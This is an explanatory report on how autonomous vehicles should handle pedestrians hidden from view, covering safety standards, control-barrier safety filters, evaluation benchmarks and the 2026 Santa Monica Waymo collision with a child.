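Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include a child behind a parked car among their examples of blocked views, but they allow the car to assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter its path. Under that assumption, the car has no reason to slow down for the child. The limits can depend on location, so a regulator could require a more cautious assumption on residential streets.

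### Agreeing on what is reasonable

IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, tried to make such assumptions explicit in IEEE 2846, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). An overview that IEEE prepared shortly beforehand defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

The standard covers a set of common situations, including junctions with blocked views. For each, it lists the features of other road users' movement that developers must assume a limit for. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these include speed, change of direction and response time.

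The overview writes the limits as symbols, such as v_max, and leaves their values to be chosen separately. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose values for a particular context and update them as the situation changes. In January 2022, the overview found only two assumptions about such limits in existing regulations, both about braking. One, in German rules, allowed an autonomous vehicle to assume that the vehicle in front would brake at no more than 10 m/s².

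An amendment in May 2026 added more situations and types of road user, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. These companies know a lot about road users' behaviour, but stricter assumptions would require some of them to run their vehicles more slowly.

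### How fast might a hidden child run?

The speed at which a car can safely pass a parked van depends heavily on the assumed speed of a hidden pedestrian. A pedestrian who comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path and moves straight towards it at u m/s reaches the path after T = 1.5/u seconds.

At speed v, a car less than vT away gets past the crossing point before the pedestrian arrives. A car farther away has to stop. The hardest case is a car at a distance of vT, which can stop in time only if:

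v·t + v²/(2b) ≤ v·T, so v ≤ 2b(T − t)

With a delay t of 0.2 s and braking b of 8 m/s², the highest safe speed is 16(1.5/u − 0.2). The overview of IEEE 2846 lists pedestrian speeds from earlier research, which supply all but the first row of this table:

| Assumed pedestrian | Speed | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow walk | 0.84 m/s | 1.79 s | 57 mph |
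| Average walk | 1.5 m/s | 1.00 s | 29 mph |
| Fastest walk in a laboratory study | 1.8 m/s | 0.83 s | 23 mph |
| Fastest jog in the same study | 4.0 m/s | 0.38 s | 6 mph |
| Fastest jaywalker in another study | 4.6 m/s | 0.33 s | 5 mph |
| Fastest recorded run | 12.4 m/s | 0.12 s | None |

In the last row, the pedestrian reaches the car's path before the car begins to brake. The calculation also leaves out pedestrians who walk into the side of the car.

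Even when the formula is correct, each speed is safe only for pedestrians who move no faster than assumed. Suppose engineers assume that pedestrians walk at an average speed and let the car pass at 29 mph, but a child runs out at 4 m/s. In the worst case, the car is 4.8 m away when the child appears and hits the child at about 25 mph.

If the car moves over to leave another metre of room, its highest safe speed for someone running at 4 m/s rises from 6 to 15 mph.

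*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) tested a planner that keeps track of hidden areas. In one simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from between two parked cars. The planner detected the person 6.5 m away, stopped and waited. A planner that ignored hidden areas swerved and missed the pedestrian by 0.3 m. But the pedestrian walked at 0.84 m/s, little more than half the average walking speed and exactly the maximum that the first planner assumed. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone ran.

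### Filters that correct a planner

Engineers can enforce rules like these with a safety filter, which takes the action a planner has chosen and changes it only when necessary. A common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the car is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. Ames and Xu (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping. In a simple version, the filter requires:

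dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α controls how quickly h may fall. As h gets closer to zero, the filter lets it fall more slowly, so it never drops below zero.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road at distance d, and the car must stop at least 2 m short. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², we can use its remaining distance after a full stop:

h = d − 2 − v²/(2 × 5)

With α = 1 per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration to 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, this gives:

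| Distance to the pedestrian | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 18 m | 4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 8 m | −1 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

If a learned planner would hold its speed at a distance of 20 m, the filter makes it brake at 1 m/s². If the planner would brake at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) notes that the conditions are much simpler when there is only one control input. Here, the filter only has to pick the lower of two accelerations. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) applies a barrier function to a planner that generates whole paths with a neural network.

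The filter in this example needs to know where the pedestrian is. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to hidden obstacles by adding reachability, which means calculating everywhere something could get to in a given time. Its filter starts with the area a robot can't see and expands it in every direction at an assumed top speed. At 1 m/s, the area grows by 2 m on every side over two seconds, plus an allowance for the size of the robot and the obstacle.

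The filter also keeps a backup manoeuvre ready, such as moving away from the hidden area. It allows the planner's action if the robot could still switch to the backup and stay out of the growing area. Otherwise, it changes the action just enough to keep the backup available.

Kim and colleagues tested this with two small wheeled robots, one of which approached from behind a wall. With a filter that accounted for only visible obstacles, the other robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the wall before the approaching robot came into view.

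The filter is proven to avoid any hidden obstacle that moves as assumed. Even so, in the most crowded simulations, it completed only 86% of runs with a robot that had limited steering and 70% with one that had limited acceleration. In the other runs, the robot collided or the filter couldn't find an allowed action. The hard-constraint methods tested for comparison did worse.

The proof does not fully cover the simulations. It holds only if the robot has a safe backup every time new observations change the hidden area, and the filter can't ensure this. The software checks the backup only at intervals, so it could miss a violation between checks. When Kim and colleagues relaxed the condition on where the backup must end, the robot with limited acceleration did better in crowded scenes, but the proof no longer applied.

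These robots moved at no more than 1 m/s. For a car, engineers might need to assume that a child hidden behind a van can run at 4 m/s. After two seconds, the area the child could reach would extend 8 m from the van, which is more than the width of many streets.

### Combining learned and fixed parts

Waymo's validation layer applies a similar check to a learned planner's trajectories, based on physical limits and traffic law. If a proposed trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop", according to Waymo. Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

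Waymo explains in its December 2025 post that these checks are possible because its main AI model explicitly describes objects and the road layout, in addition to producing internal signals that people can't read directly. Software can check whether a trajectory passes too close to a cyclist only if it has the cyclist's position in a usable form.

Waymo calls the layer independent, but the same part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for checking them, so the layer, like the Critic, could share the planner's mistakes. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has other sources of information. It also doesn't publish the limits, how often the layer rejects a trajectory, or what the car does after a rejection.

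The layer is partly AI-based, so it can't have a proof like the one for RSS unless its fixed rules override the AI-based part. Checking against traffic law doesn't ensure that a car obeys every law, and Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses.

In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches differently, by training a network to estimate the risk from hidden vehicles and putting its output into a hand-written cost. Recordings contain few encounters with hidden vehicles, so they generated more by placing vehicles in lanes the car couldn't see and steering them towards a conflict. The network learned where hidden traffic was likely to be and where it might collide with the car.

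The planner's cost has four terms, for smoothness, progress, distance from visible obstacles and hidden risk. The last is:

C_risk = Σ Rᵢvᵢ²

Rᵢ is the learned risk at point i on the route, from 0 to 1, and vᵢ is the car's speed there. Halving the speed cuts this cost to a quarter, as it does braking distance.

This term is still a penalty. Suppose the planner's target is to cover 10 m in the next second, and its cost is (v − 10)² + Rv², where v is the speed in m/s and R is the predicted risk. The speed with the lowest cost is 10/(1 + R), which is 10 m/s with no risk, 6.7 m/s with a risk of 0.5 and 5 m/s with the maximum risk of 1. The car never slows below 5 m/s, however dangerous the spot, unless an engineer changes the weights. If the network predicts no risk at a dangerous spot, the car doesn't slow down at all.

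Jia and colleagues compared their method with several others on 100 recorded scenes. One of the other methods used reachability to set a speed limit that the car couldn't exceed.

| Planner | Average shortest time to collision | Moments with less than 3 s to a collision | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 16.29 | 1.38 |
| Speed limit based on reachability | 4.37 s | 10.64 | 0.30 |
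| Risk map trained on recordings only | 4.91 s | 10.02 | 0.71 |
| Risk map with generated encounters | 7.72 s | 5.41 | 0.68 |

The generated encounters made a big difference. The risk map also did much better than the speed limit on both measures of time to collision. But the speed limit had a much better risk score, which is the sum of risk times speed along the route. Jia and colleagues suggest that the speed limit scored better because it slowed the car down.

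The results don't include trip times, so it's unclear which planner better balanced safety and progress. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car. All the generated hidden road users were vehicles in lanes, so the results don't show whether the map would slow a car for a child behind a van.

Engineers could combine the learned risk map with a fixed speed limit. The car would slow down further wherever the map showed extra risk, but an error in the map could never raise the car's speed above the limit.

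### What margins miss and what they cost

A margin can protect people only if the car has detected them or knows it can't see the area where they might be. The scope of IEEE 2846 explicitly excludes errors in perception and prediction (IEEE, *WG*). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios the same thing about AI in general: "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much".

Perception errors have partial remedies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems, and Kim and colleagues' filter can add extra distance to allow for errors in position. If the car's estimate of a child's position is off by 30 cm, the extra distance can make up for the error, but it can't help if the car doesn't detect the child at all.

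A fixed margin is also the same outside a school at 8:30 in the morning as on an empty street at midnight, unless engineers make it depend on place and time. They could assume that a hidden pedestrian moves at 4 m/s near schools at drop-off time and at 1.5 m/s elsewhere. In the parked-van example, the higher assumed speed would reduce the car's safe speed from 29 to 6 mph. IEEE 3321 supports such adjustments, but engineers have to anticipate each situation. A ball rolling into an ordinary street would not change the margin unless a rule covered that case.

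A learned model could recognise more of these hints and raise the assumed pedestrian speed when it found one. If engineers also set a minimum for that speed, the guarantee would still hold for pedestrians slower than the minimum.

Wide margins can also stop a car from making progress. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) simulated a car approaching a crossing partly hidden by another vehicle. A rule that reduced speed near hidden areas slowed the car to about 2 m/s. Because the planner's look-ahead distance shrank with speed, it could no longer find a way around the vehicle blocking the car's view. Under a planner without the rule, the car sped up and narrowly missed a hidden pedestrian.

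A simple solution to this failure is to let the planner look far enough ahead at any speed. Choosing the size of a margin is harder. In the AutoCost experiments, for example, robots with tripled margins stayed safe but lost much of their reward.

Caution can also lead to rear-end collisions, as it did in Ma and colleagues' tests, although the following cars in those tests couldn't brake. Real drivers can brake, but they need time to react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 24 mph. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the car behind never gets closer than 9 m.

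Under RSS, the driver in this example is at fault for following too closely, but that doesn't prevent the collision. The people behind are much safer if the margin makes the car ease off well before the van than if it makes the car brake hard at the last moment.

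## How can caution and urgency be measured?

A car that passes a parked van without hitting anyone may have slowed down in case a child ran out, or it may have kept its speed when no child happened to be there. Telling these apart by counting collisions would take far too many passes, so engineers use other measures. Most of these capture how a car responds to a danger it can already see, and few capture how it drove before the danger was visible.

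### Time to collision

Time to collision, the time left before impact if nothing changes, is the distance d divided by the speed u at which the gap is closing:

TTC = d/u

A car closing at 10 m/s on a pedestrian standing in the road 20 m ahead has a time to collision of 2 s. This time is infinite if the gap isn't closing, so Schumann and colleagues use its inverse, closing speed divided by distance (u/d), which is then zero. If the inverse is high when a car starts braking, the car responded late.

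The same time to collision (TTC) can mean different levels of danger. The deceleration needed to stop is u²/(2d), or u/(2 × TTC), where u is the closing speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. With one second left, a car closing at 5 m/s has to brake at 2.5 m/s², while one closing at 15 m/s has to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

Time to collision is undefined for a child hidden behind a van until the child comes into view. If the child steps out 8 m ahead, it is immediately 0.7 s for a car at 25 mph and just over 1 s for a car at 17 mph. The slower car's caution appears in the record only then. If the child stays behind the van, the measure shows no difference between the cars. Even an evaluator who knows where the child is can't compute a value, because a child standing still beside the road isn't on a collision course with either car.

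A planner can also get good values by not going far. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared six planners on real street scenes with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path. In the Boston scenes, DiffusionDrive came within 1.5 s of the pedestrian in 3.2% of cases, the lowest share, while SimLingo did so in 61.3%, the highest. But DiffusionDrive typically planned to travel half as far as the human driver had, and SimLingo more than twice as far.

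### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Another approach is to simulate a human driver in the same emergency and compare the results. Waymo built a reference model for this called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted, so it is a higher standard than the average driver.

According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a fixed reaction time would be a poor standard because it overestimates how long people take to react when danger develops quickly and underestimates it when danger develops slowly. It is also often unclear when to start timing. NIEON measures reaction time from the moment of surprise, when events begin to contradict what the driver expected.

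*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes how Waymo predicts a driver's response time. For each type of conflict, Waymo defines what the driver expects at first, such as the car ahead keeping its speed, and a surprising alternative, such as that car braking hard. It then marks when the evidence for the alternative begins and ends. A statistical model predicts the response time from the interval between those two points, called the ramp-up time. Waymo fitted such models to crashes and near-crashes recorded during everyday driving in which drivers had their eyes on the road.

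Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fitted rule gives a response time of 0.5 s plus half the ramp-up time. If a car ahead brakes abruptly and the ramp-up takes 0.2 s, the driver responds after 0.6 s. If a car creeps out of a side road and the ramp-up takes 2 s, the driver responds after 1.5 s.

Once NIEON responds, it reaches its full braking of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 s. Waymo took these values from human crashes and near-crashes too. Scanlon and colleagues also simulated NIEON swerving to either side while braking.

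Waymo tested its driving software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Engineers reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes, and the software replaced one of the drivers. In 39 of these simulations, it had to respond to someone else's surprising action. In three of those, it was hit from behind and could not have prevented the collision. In another 20, it avoided a collision without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. The other 16 required hard braking or swerving.

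NIEON prevented 10 of the 16 collisions (62.5%) and the Waymo Driver prevented 12 (75%). NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. The Waymo Driver reduced it more, by 93%, mainly because it responded earlier.

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence, and Waymo ran the comparison itself. The whole difference came from junctions, where a vehicle turned left across the car's path. Both drivers avoided all seven conflicts that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, so the result doesn't show that Waymo's software responds better to people on foot.

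Scanlon and colleagues describe a more basic limit. NIEON takes over from the automated vehicle only when the conflict starts, at the speed and position the vehicle already has, so the comparison tests only the urgent response.

In the earlier stopping example, a car at 25 mph responded within 0.2 s and still hit someone 8 m ahead at about 13 mph. The benchmark model driver, NIEON, would also start at 25 mph, and if its response took 1 s, it would hit the person at full speed, so the automated car does far better than the benchmark. But a careful driver who had approached at 10 mph would have stopped in under 6 m, even with the 1 s delay. Any such estimate, including Waymo's figure of 14 mph for an attentive driver in the Santa Monica collision, depends on the model driver's starting speed.

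In one of the Chandler crashes, NIEON hit the other vehicle slightly faster than the original driver had. NIEON inherited its speed from Waymo's software, which drove at the speed limit, while the original driver had been travelling just below it.

The 20 collisions that Waymo's software avoided without urgent action are evidence of anticipatory caution. But the study had no human standard to compare them with. Scanlon and colleagues say that such a standard would require a second reference model of how people avoid getting into conflicts.

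### What ReD adds

In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver), the active inference model of collision avoidance that Schumann and colleagues tested against human drivers. Whereas NIEON has a predicted response time and a fixed set of manoeuvres, ReD keeps updating its beliefs and can change its plan partway through. In one simulated emergency at 25 m/s, it replanned three times while braking and steering around the car ahead. ReD also doesn't need anyone to mark by hand when the surprise begins, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenes.

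Waymo says ReD can also model "proactive avoidance", which means anticipating risks and staying out of conflicts. The published comparisons with human drivers don't test this, because they all begin with another vehicle suddenly doing something dangerous.

If evaluators let ReD choose its own speed past a parked van, that speed would depend on the probability it assigns to a hidden pedestrian. Engström and colleagues set this probability by hand in the model that ReD builds on. Without data on how much careful people slow down, the benchmark for caution would largely reflect a number its designers picked.

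### Official tests

Regulators also use model drivers. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on highways, and its 2021 version bases some performance requirements on a model of a competent driver with a fixed response time. Waymo's argument about reaction times implies that such a standard is too easy for a car to beat in sudden emergencies and too hard in ones that develop slowly. Highways have few pedestrians, so meeting the standard is no evidence that a car is careful around children.

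Tests of automatic emergency braking include pedestrians. In a standard adopted in 2024, the US road safety regulator gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit most new light vehicles with emergency braking that works for pedestrians by day and night. Ratings organisations run their own tests. Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian* lists a child running from behind parked vehicles, an adult crossing, and a pedestrian crossing a road that the car is turning into. Euro NCAP's latest protocol for frontal collisions took effect in January 2026.

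IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, tests cars with an adult-sized dummy at night and a child-sized one in daylight. Cars earn points for how much they slow down. If a car does better with the child-sized dummy, the daylight may be the reason.

Testers drive the car towards a dummy at set speeds. That makes sense for a braking system that assists a human driver, but an automated car chooses its own speed, and these tests don't measure whether it would have slowed down earlier.

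*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) turns Euro NCAP's scenarios into a test for planners. It simulates 356 scenes with a car, pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle on a collision course, each paired with a twin scene that omits the hazard. The planner receives the scene at the last moment when braking at 6 m/s² would still prevent the collision. To pass a pair, it must avoid the hazard and must not brake hard or swerve in the twin. The paper also includes a similar test built from dashcam recordings of collisions and near misses.

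| Planner | Euro NCAP pairs passed | Dashcam pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes at 6 m/s² | 0% | 6.7% |
| BADAS-3.0, one camera | 15.4% | 39.3% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 5.8% | 18.2% |
| SimWAM, after reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% |
| The recorded human driver | not tested | 44.9% |

The twins change the results considerably. Always braking avoided every simulated collision, but it passed no pairs because it also braked on every empty road. BADAS-3.0 did best, and with a wider view from three cameras it passed 19.1% of the Euro NCAP pairs. It still failed most of the tests, even though Goldshmidt and colleagues designed both the planner and the tests.

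BADAS-3.0 passed 20.2% of the test's dashcam pairs when it picked the most human-like of its six candidate trajectories. Retraining only the part that makes this choice, so that it prefers candidates that avoid collisions, raised the pass rate to 39.3% with no increase in false braking.

Every scene starts at the last moment, so the test measures urgent response rather than anticipatory caution. The twins don't measure anticipatory caution either, because a planner fails a twin for braking only if its deceleration averages more than 3.5 m/s² over half a second. A planner that slows gently on an empty road gets the same result as one that holds its speed.

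### Scores on recorded drives

Researchers often score planners on recorded driving. The simplest score is the average distance between the planned trajectory and the one the human drove. When Yang and colleagues edited pedestrians out of the images, this distance changed by at most 7 cm for each of the six planners they tested, so a planner could miss a pedestrian with little effect on its score.

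The Rater Feedback Score, which Xu and colleagues developed at Waymo, uses human judgement. For each scene, trained raters pick the moment when a critical event becomes visible and score three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of which must be good, from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts at 10 and typically loses 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

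The planner's trajectory then gets a score from each rated trajectory, based on how close it is after three and five seconds:

score = r × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here r is the rating, and e is the planner's distance from the rated trajectory divided by the distance allowed, using whichever is larger of the sideways and forward values. Within the allowed distance, the planner gets the full rating. At 20% beyond it, a rating of 10 becomes 6.3. At each of the two times, the planner keeps the best of its three scores. The final score is the average of those two best scores, with a minimum of 4.

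Rater scores account for multiple acceptable maneuvers better than distance to a single recording does. If raters approve of both waiting behind a cyclist and overtaking with plenty of room, a planner can score well by doing either. The two measures also rank planners differently. In Waymo's 2025 challenge, WayNet was among the closest to the recorded trajectories, but most other entries had a higher rater score. HMVLM was farther from the recordings than many others, but its rater score was near the top.

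For measuring caution, though, the allowed distances are large. At 25 mph, a plan can be 1 m to the side of a rated trajectory after three seconds and still get the full rating, even if that metre brings it closer to a cyclist. Speed has a wide tolerance too. If the best-rated trajectory slows from 25 to 19 mph over five seconds, a plan that holds 25 mph ends up 6.7 m farther along. That is within the 7.2 m allowed, so the plan gets the same score, even if the raters preferred the slower trajectory because a child was at the kerb.

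Because no plan can score below 4, the average also doesn't show how bad the worst plans are. A planner that scores 9 in four fifths of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 8, whether the bad plans were odd or would have killed someone. The best entry that Xu and colleagues list from 2025, Poutine, averaged 7.99, and GGDriver reached 8.11 in 2026. Going from 4 to 10 in 2% of scenes would produce the same gain of 0.12.

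NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, checks plans against the recorded movements of other road users. It multiplies pass-or-fail checks, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to collision. Unlike the rater score, it can give a plan zero for hitting someone. But it needs labelled positions for everything the car might hit, which Xu and colleagues point out is impractical for something like a flock of birds. NAVSIM can also penalise a car heavily for leaving the road to avoid an emergency.

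A planner can score high on NAVSIM and still respond badly to danger. After reinforcement learning, SimWAM scored 91.9 out of 100, compared with 91.1 for the best version of BADAS-3.0, but it passed none of the emergency pairs. Yang and colleagues ranked six planners by an extended version of the score, once on 783 scenes from Singapore and once on the 246 of those scenes with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path. The two rankings were unrelated. AutoVLA came first overall and fifth near pedestrians, mostly because differences in following the road layout dominated the overall score.

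These are all open-loop scores, so each rates a single plan made at one moment in a recorded drive. The planner can't correct a mistake half a second later, and other road users don't react to its choices. The recording also fixes the car's starting speed and position. If the recorded driver had already slowed down for a crossing, every planner starts at that lower speed and benefits from the driver's caution.

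### The same scene with and without a pedestrian

Researchers can test whether a planner responds to a pedestrian by changing only the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians from real images and compared each planner's plans with and without them. They checked the edits with separate detection software, which found the pedestrian in all the original images but only 8.5% of the edited ones.

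A further test looked at 787 cases from the Singapore scenes in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where that person really went. Including the pedestrian both moved the plan by an average of at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). The typical plan did not slow down or move over.

On a second set of scenes, they combined four changes into one number:

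HS = ¼[ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS)]

Each Δ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased:

- A is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't.
- C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1.
- T is the share of the 2.5-second plan that passes before the car first comes within 1 m.
- S is the average clearance in metres, and tanh keeps a large change in it from dominating the total.

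Suppose a plan hits the pedestrian when they are erased but stays 0.6 m away when they are visible. If it also comes within 1 m later (T rises from 0.5 to 0.8) and gains half a metre of average clearance, HS is (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.46)/4 = 0.59. The six planners scored between 0.00 and 0.10. The score was 0.57 when the human driver's real trajectory replaced the plan made with the pedestrian visible, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because human driving differs from a planner's for many reasons besides the pedestrian.

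Yang and colleagues also darkened the images to look like night, which shouldn't change where a car needs to go in these scenes. This moved the plans roughly two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did. Without this comparison, we could easily think a planner was responding to people when it was responding to any change in the image.

The recorded car was often stationary, so Yang and colleagues set the planners' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s without changing the images. This weakens the test because some planners also receive earlier images, which would have contradicted that speed. But at the real speeds, only 1 of 53 cases showed genuine avoidance, the same rate as at the altered speeds.

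In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) added hazards to 3,181 real scenes, including people emerging suddenly, blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces. They measured how far each plan moved, whether it entered the hazard area, and how much of the required clearance it kept. The seven planners moved their plans by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 m, but still entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of scenes. To measure caution, an evaluator therefore has to check both whether the plan changed and whether the change made anyone safer.

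*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes the change in words instead of editing the image. In one example, a car is turning left, and the model answers yes or no to whether the car would need to brake or steer if a person stepped off the far kerb. The model also gives the car's path for the next three seconds. This tests whether the model can respond correctly to a pedestrian described to it, which is easier than detecting one.

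### A test that would isolate caution

None of these studies compares an adult, a child and an object in the same place. A test could do so by sending a car repeatedly down the same simulated street, with an adult, a child, a box or nothing at one spot on the kerb. The box should be about as tall as the child, so that size alone can't explain a difference. The simulation should be closed-loop and start well before the car reaches that spot, so that the car chooses its own approach speed.

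These invented results for the speed at which a car passes the kerb show why all four versions are necessary:

| Planner | Nothing | Box | Adult | Child | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph | Ignores the kerb |
| B | 15 mph | 15 mph | 15 mph | 15 mph | Drives slowly everywhere |
| C | 25 mph | 18 mph | 18 mph | 18 mph | Slows for any object |
| D | 25 mph | 25 mph | 21 mph | 17 mph | Slows for people, most of all for children |

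A test with only the child would rank planner B first, although B does not respond to the child. Only planner D shows the kind of caution people would want from a driver.

Speed alone isn't enough to measure caution, because a car can also move over, as the young men in the simulator study did for the child. The evaluator should therefore also record clearance and how far before the kerb the car began to brake. Hard braking for the box or for nothing would count as false braking.

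In some runs, the adult or child should step into the road. Running each of these twice would separate the two kinds of caution, once with the car arriving at the speed it chose and once at a speed the evaluator sets for every car. In the stopping example, a car that chose 17 mph would stop in time, but it would hit the child at 25 mph. Its urgent response is the same in both runs, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from its approach speed.

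Another version of the test covers a hidden child, with a parked van at the kerb and nobody in view. Time to collision is useless here, but the formula from the earlier parked-van example gives the highest speed from which the car could stop for someone stepping out. The evaluator can compare the car's actual speed with that limit on every pass, even if no child appears.

Using the same street for both the adult and child versions also saves a lot of testing. Suppose passing speeds vary between streets with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, but the difference between adult and child on the same street has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m/s. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 m/s at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 22 streets, each tested with both versions. With different streets for adults and children, the evaluator would need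 about 390 streets for each.

Yang and colleagues needed only 14 images to show that lighting affected every planner's plans more than the pedestrian did, but they estimated that measuring the response to danger would usually take hundreds. The actual number could be higher if few scenes call for a reaction.

Human drivers should take the same test in a simulator. Without their results, an evaluator could tell that planner D slows down by 4 mph more for a child than for an adult, but not whether a careful driver would slow down by 2 mph more or 10 mph more.

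## What have collisions and near misses shown about caution in deployed vehicles?

Investigators cannot repeat a real collision with a box in place of the child, so they have to judge from a single drive whether the car was careful before the danger appeared. They are now doing this in Santa Monica, California, where a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near her school on 23 January 2026. The car braked hard, so the main dispute is about its speed before braking.

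### The Santa Monica collision

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes and recommends safety changes. At about 8:30 a.m., the automated car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane.

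The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. That side was farther from the queue, so she had almost crossed the car's path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car was traveling at 17 mph before it braked, on a dry road with a 25 mph speed limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was therefore probably speeding moments before. The published figures don't show this, because a car that left the school zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before braking with a gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s². The NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed inside the school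 zone.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a 14 mph impact has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

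The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is examining how the car drove before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB puts it in the queue. Either way, vehicles stopped outside a school were a hint that children might be getting out.

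Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman says a detailed final report on that separate investigation is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

### What a lower speed would have changed

Waymo's figures allow a rough calculation, which is not an official reconstruction. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance s slows from speed v to speed u according to:

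v² − u² = 2as

With v = 17 mph and u = 6 mph, the left side is 289 − 36 = 253. A car that braked equally hard could have stopped in the same distance from √253 ≈ 15.9 mph. Starting just over 1 mph slower would have been enough to avoid hitting the girl.

This estimate assumes constant braking that begins at the same point on the road. Real braking takes a moment to build up, which could change the result slightly. Other simplifications probably make the estimate too low. The car was going slower than 6 mph at contact, and a slower car would have travelled less far before braking and given the girl more time to get across.

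The same formula shows how much faster Waymo's car reacted than the modelled human. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car took 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the human took 1.2 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human therefore started braking 2 m later, a delay of about 0.26 s at 17 mph.

If we also assume that the car took 0.2 s to begin braking, the girl came into view when it was about 4.7 m away. From that distance, other approach speeds would have had these results:

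| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Driver who brakes 0.26 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | stops | stops |

Waymo's 14 mph estimate leaves out the slower approaches if its model driver, like NIEON, began at the car's own speed.

### Would a person have driven more slowly?

The calculation shows what a slower car could have done, but not whether a human driver would have been slower. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman said that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco countered in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that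 a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision.

Koopman and Riggs could both be right, because Koopman described a careful driver and Riggs described ordinary ones. Thompson's measurements outside junior schools support Riggs, since more than a third of vehicles there broke the speed limit and drivers didn't slow down for children at the roadside. But matching those drivers would be a poor standard for a machine that is supposed to be careful.

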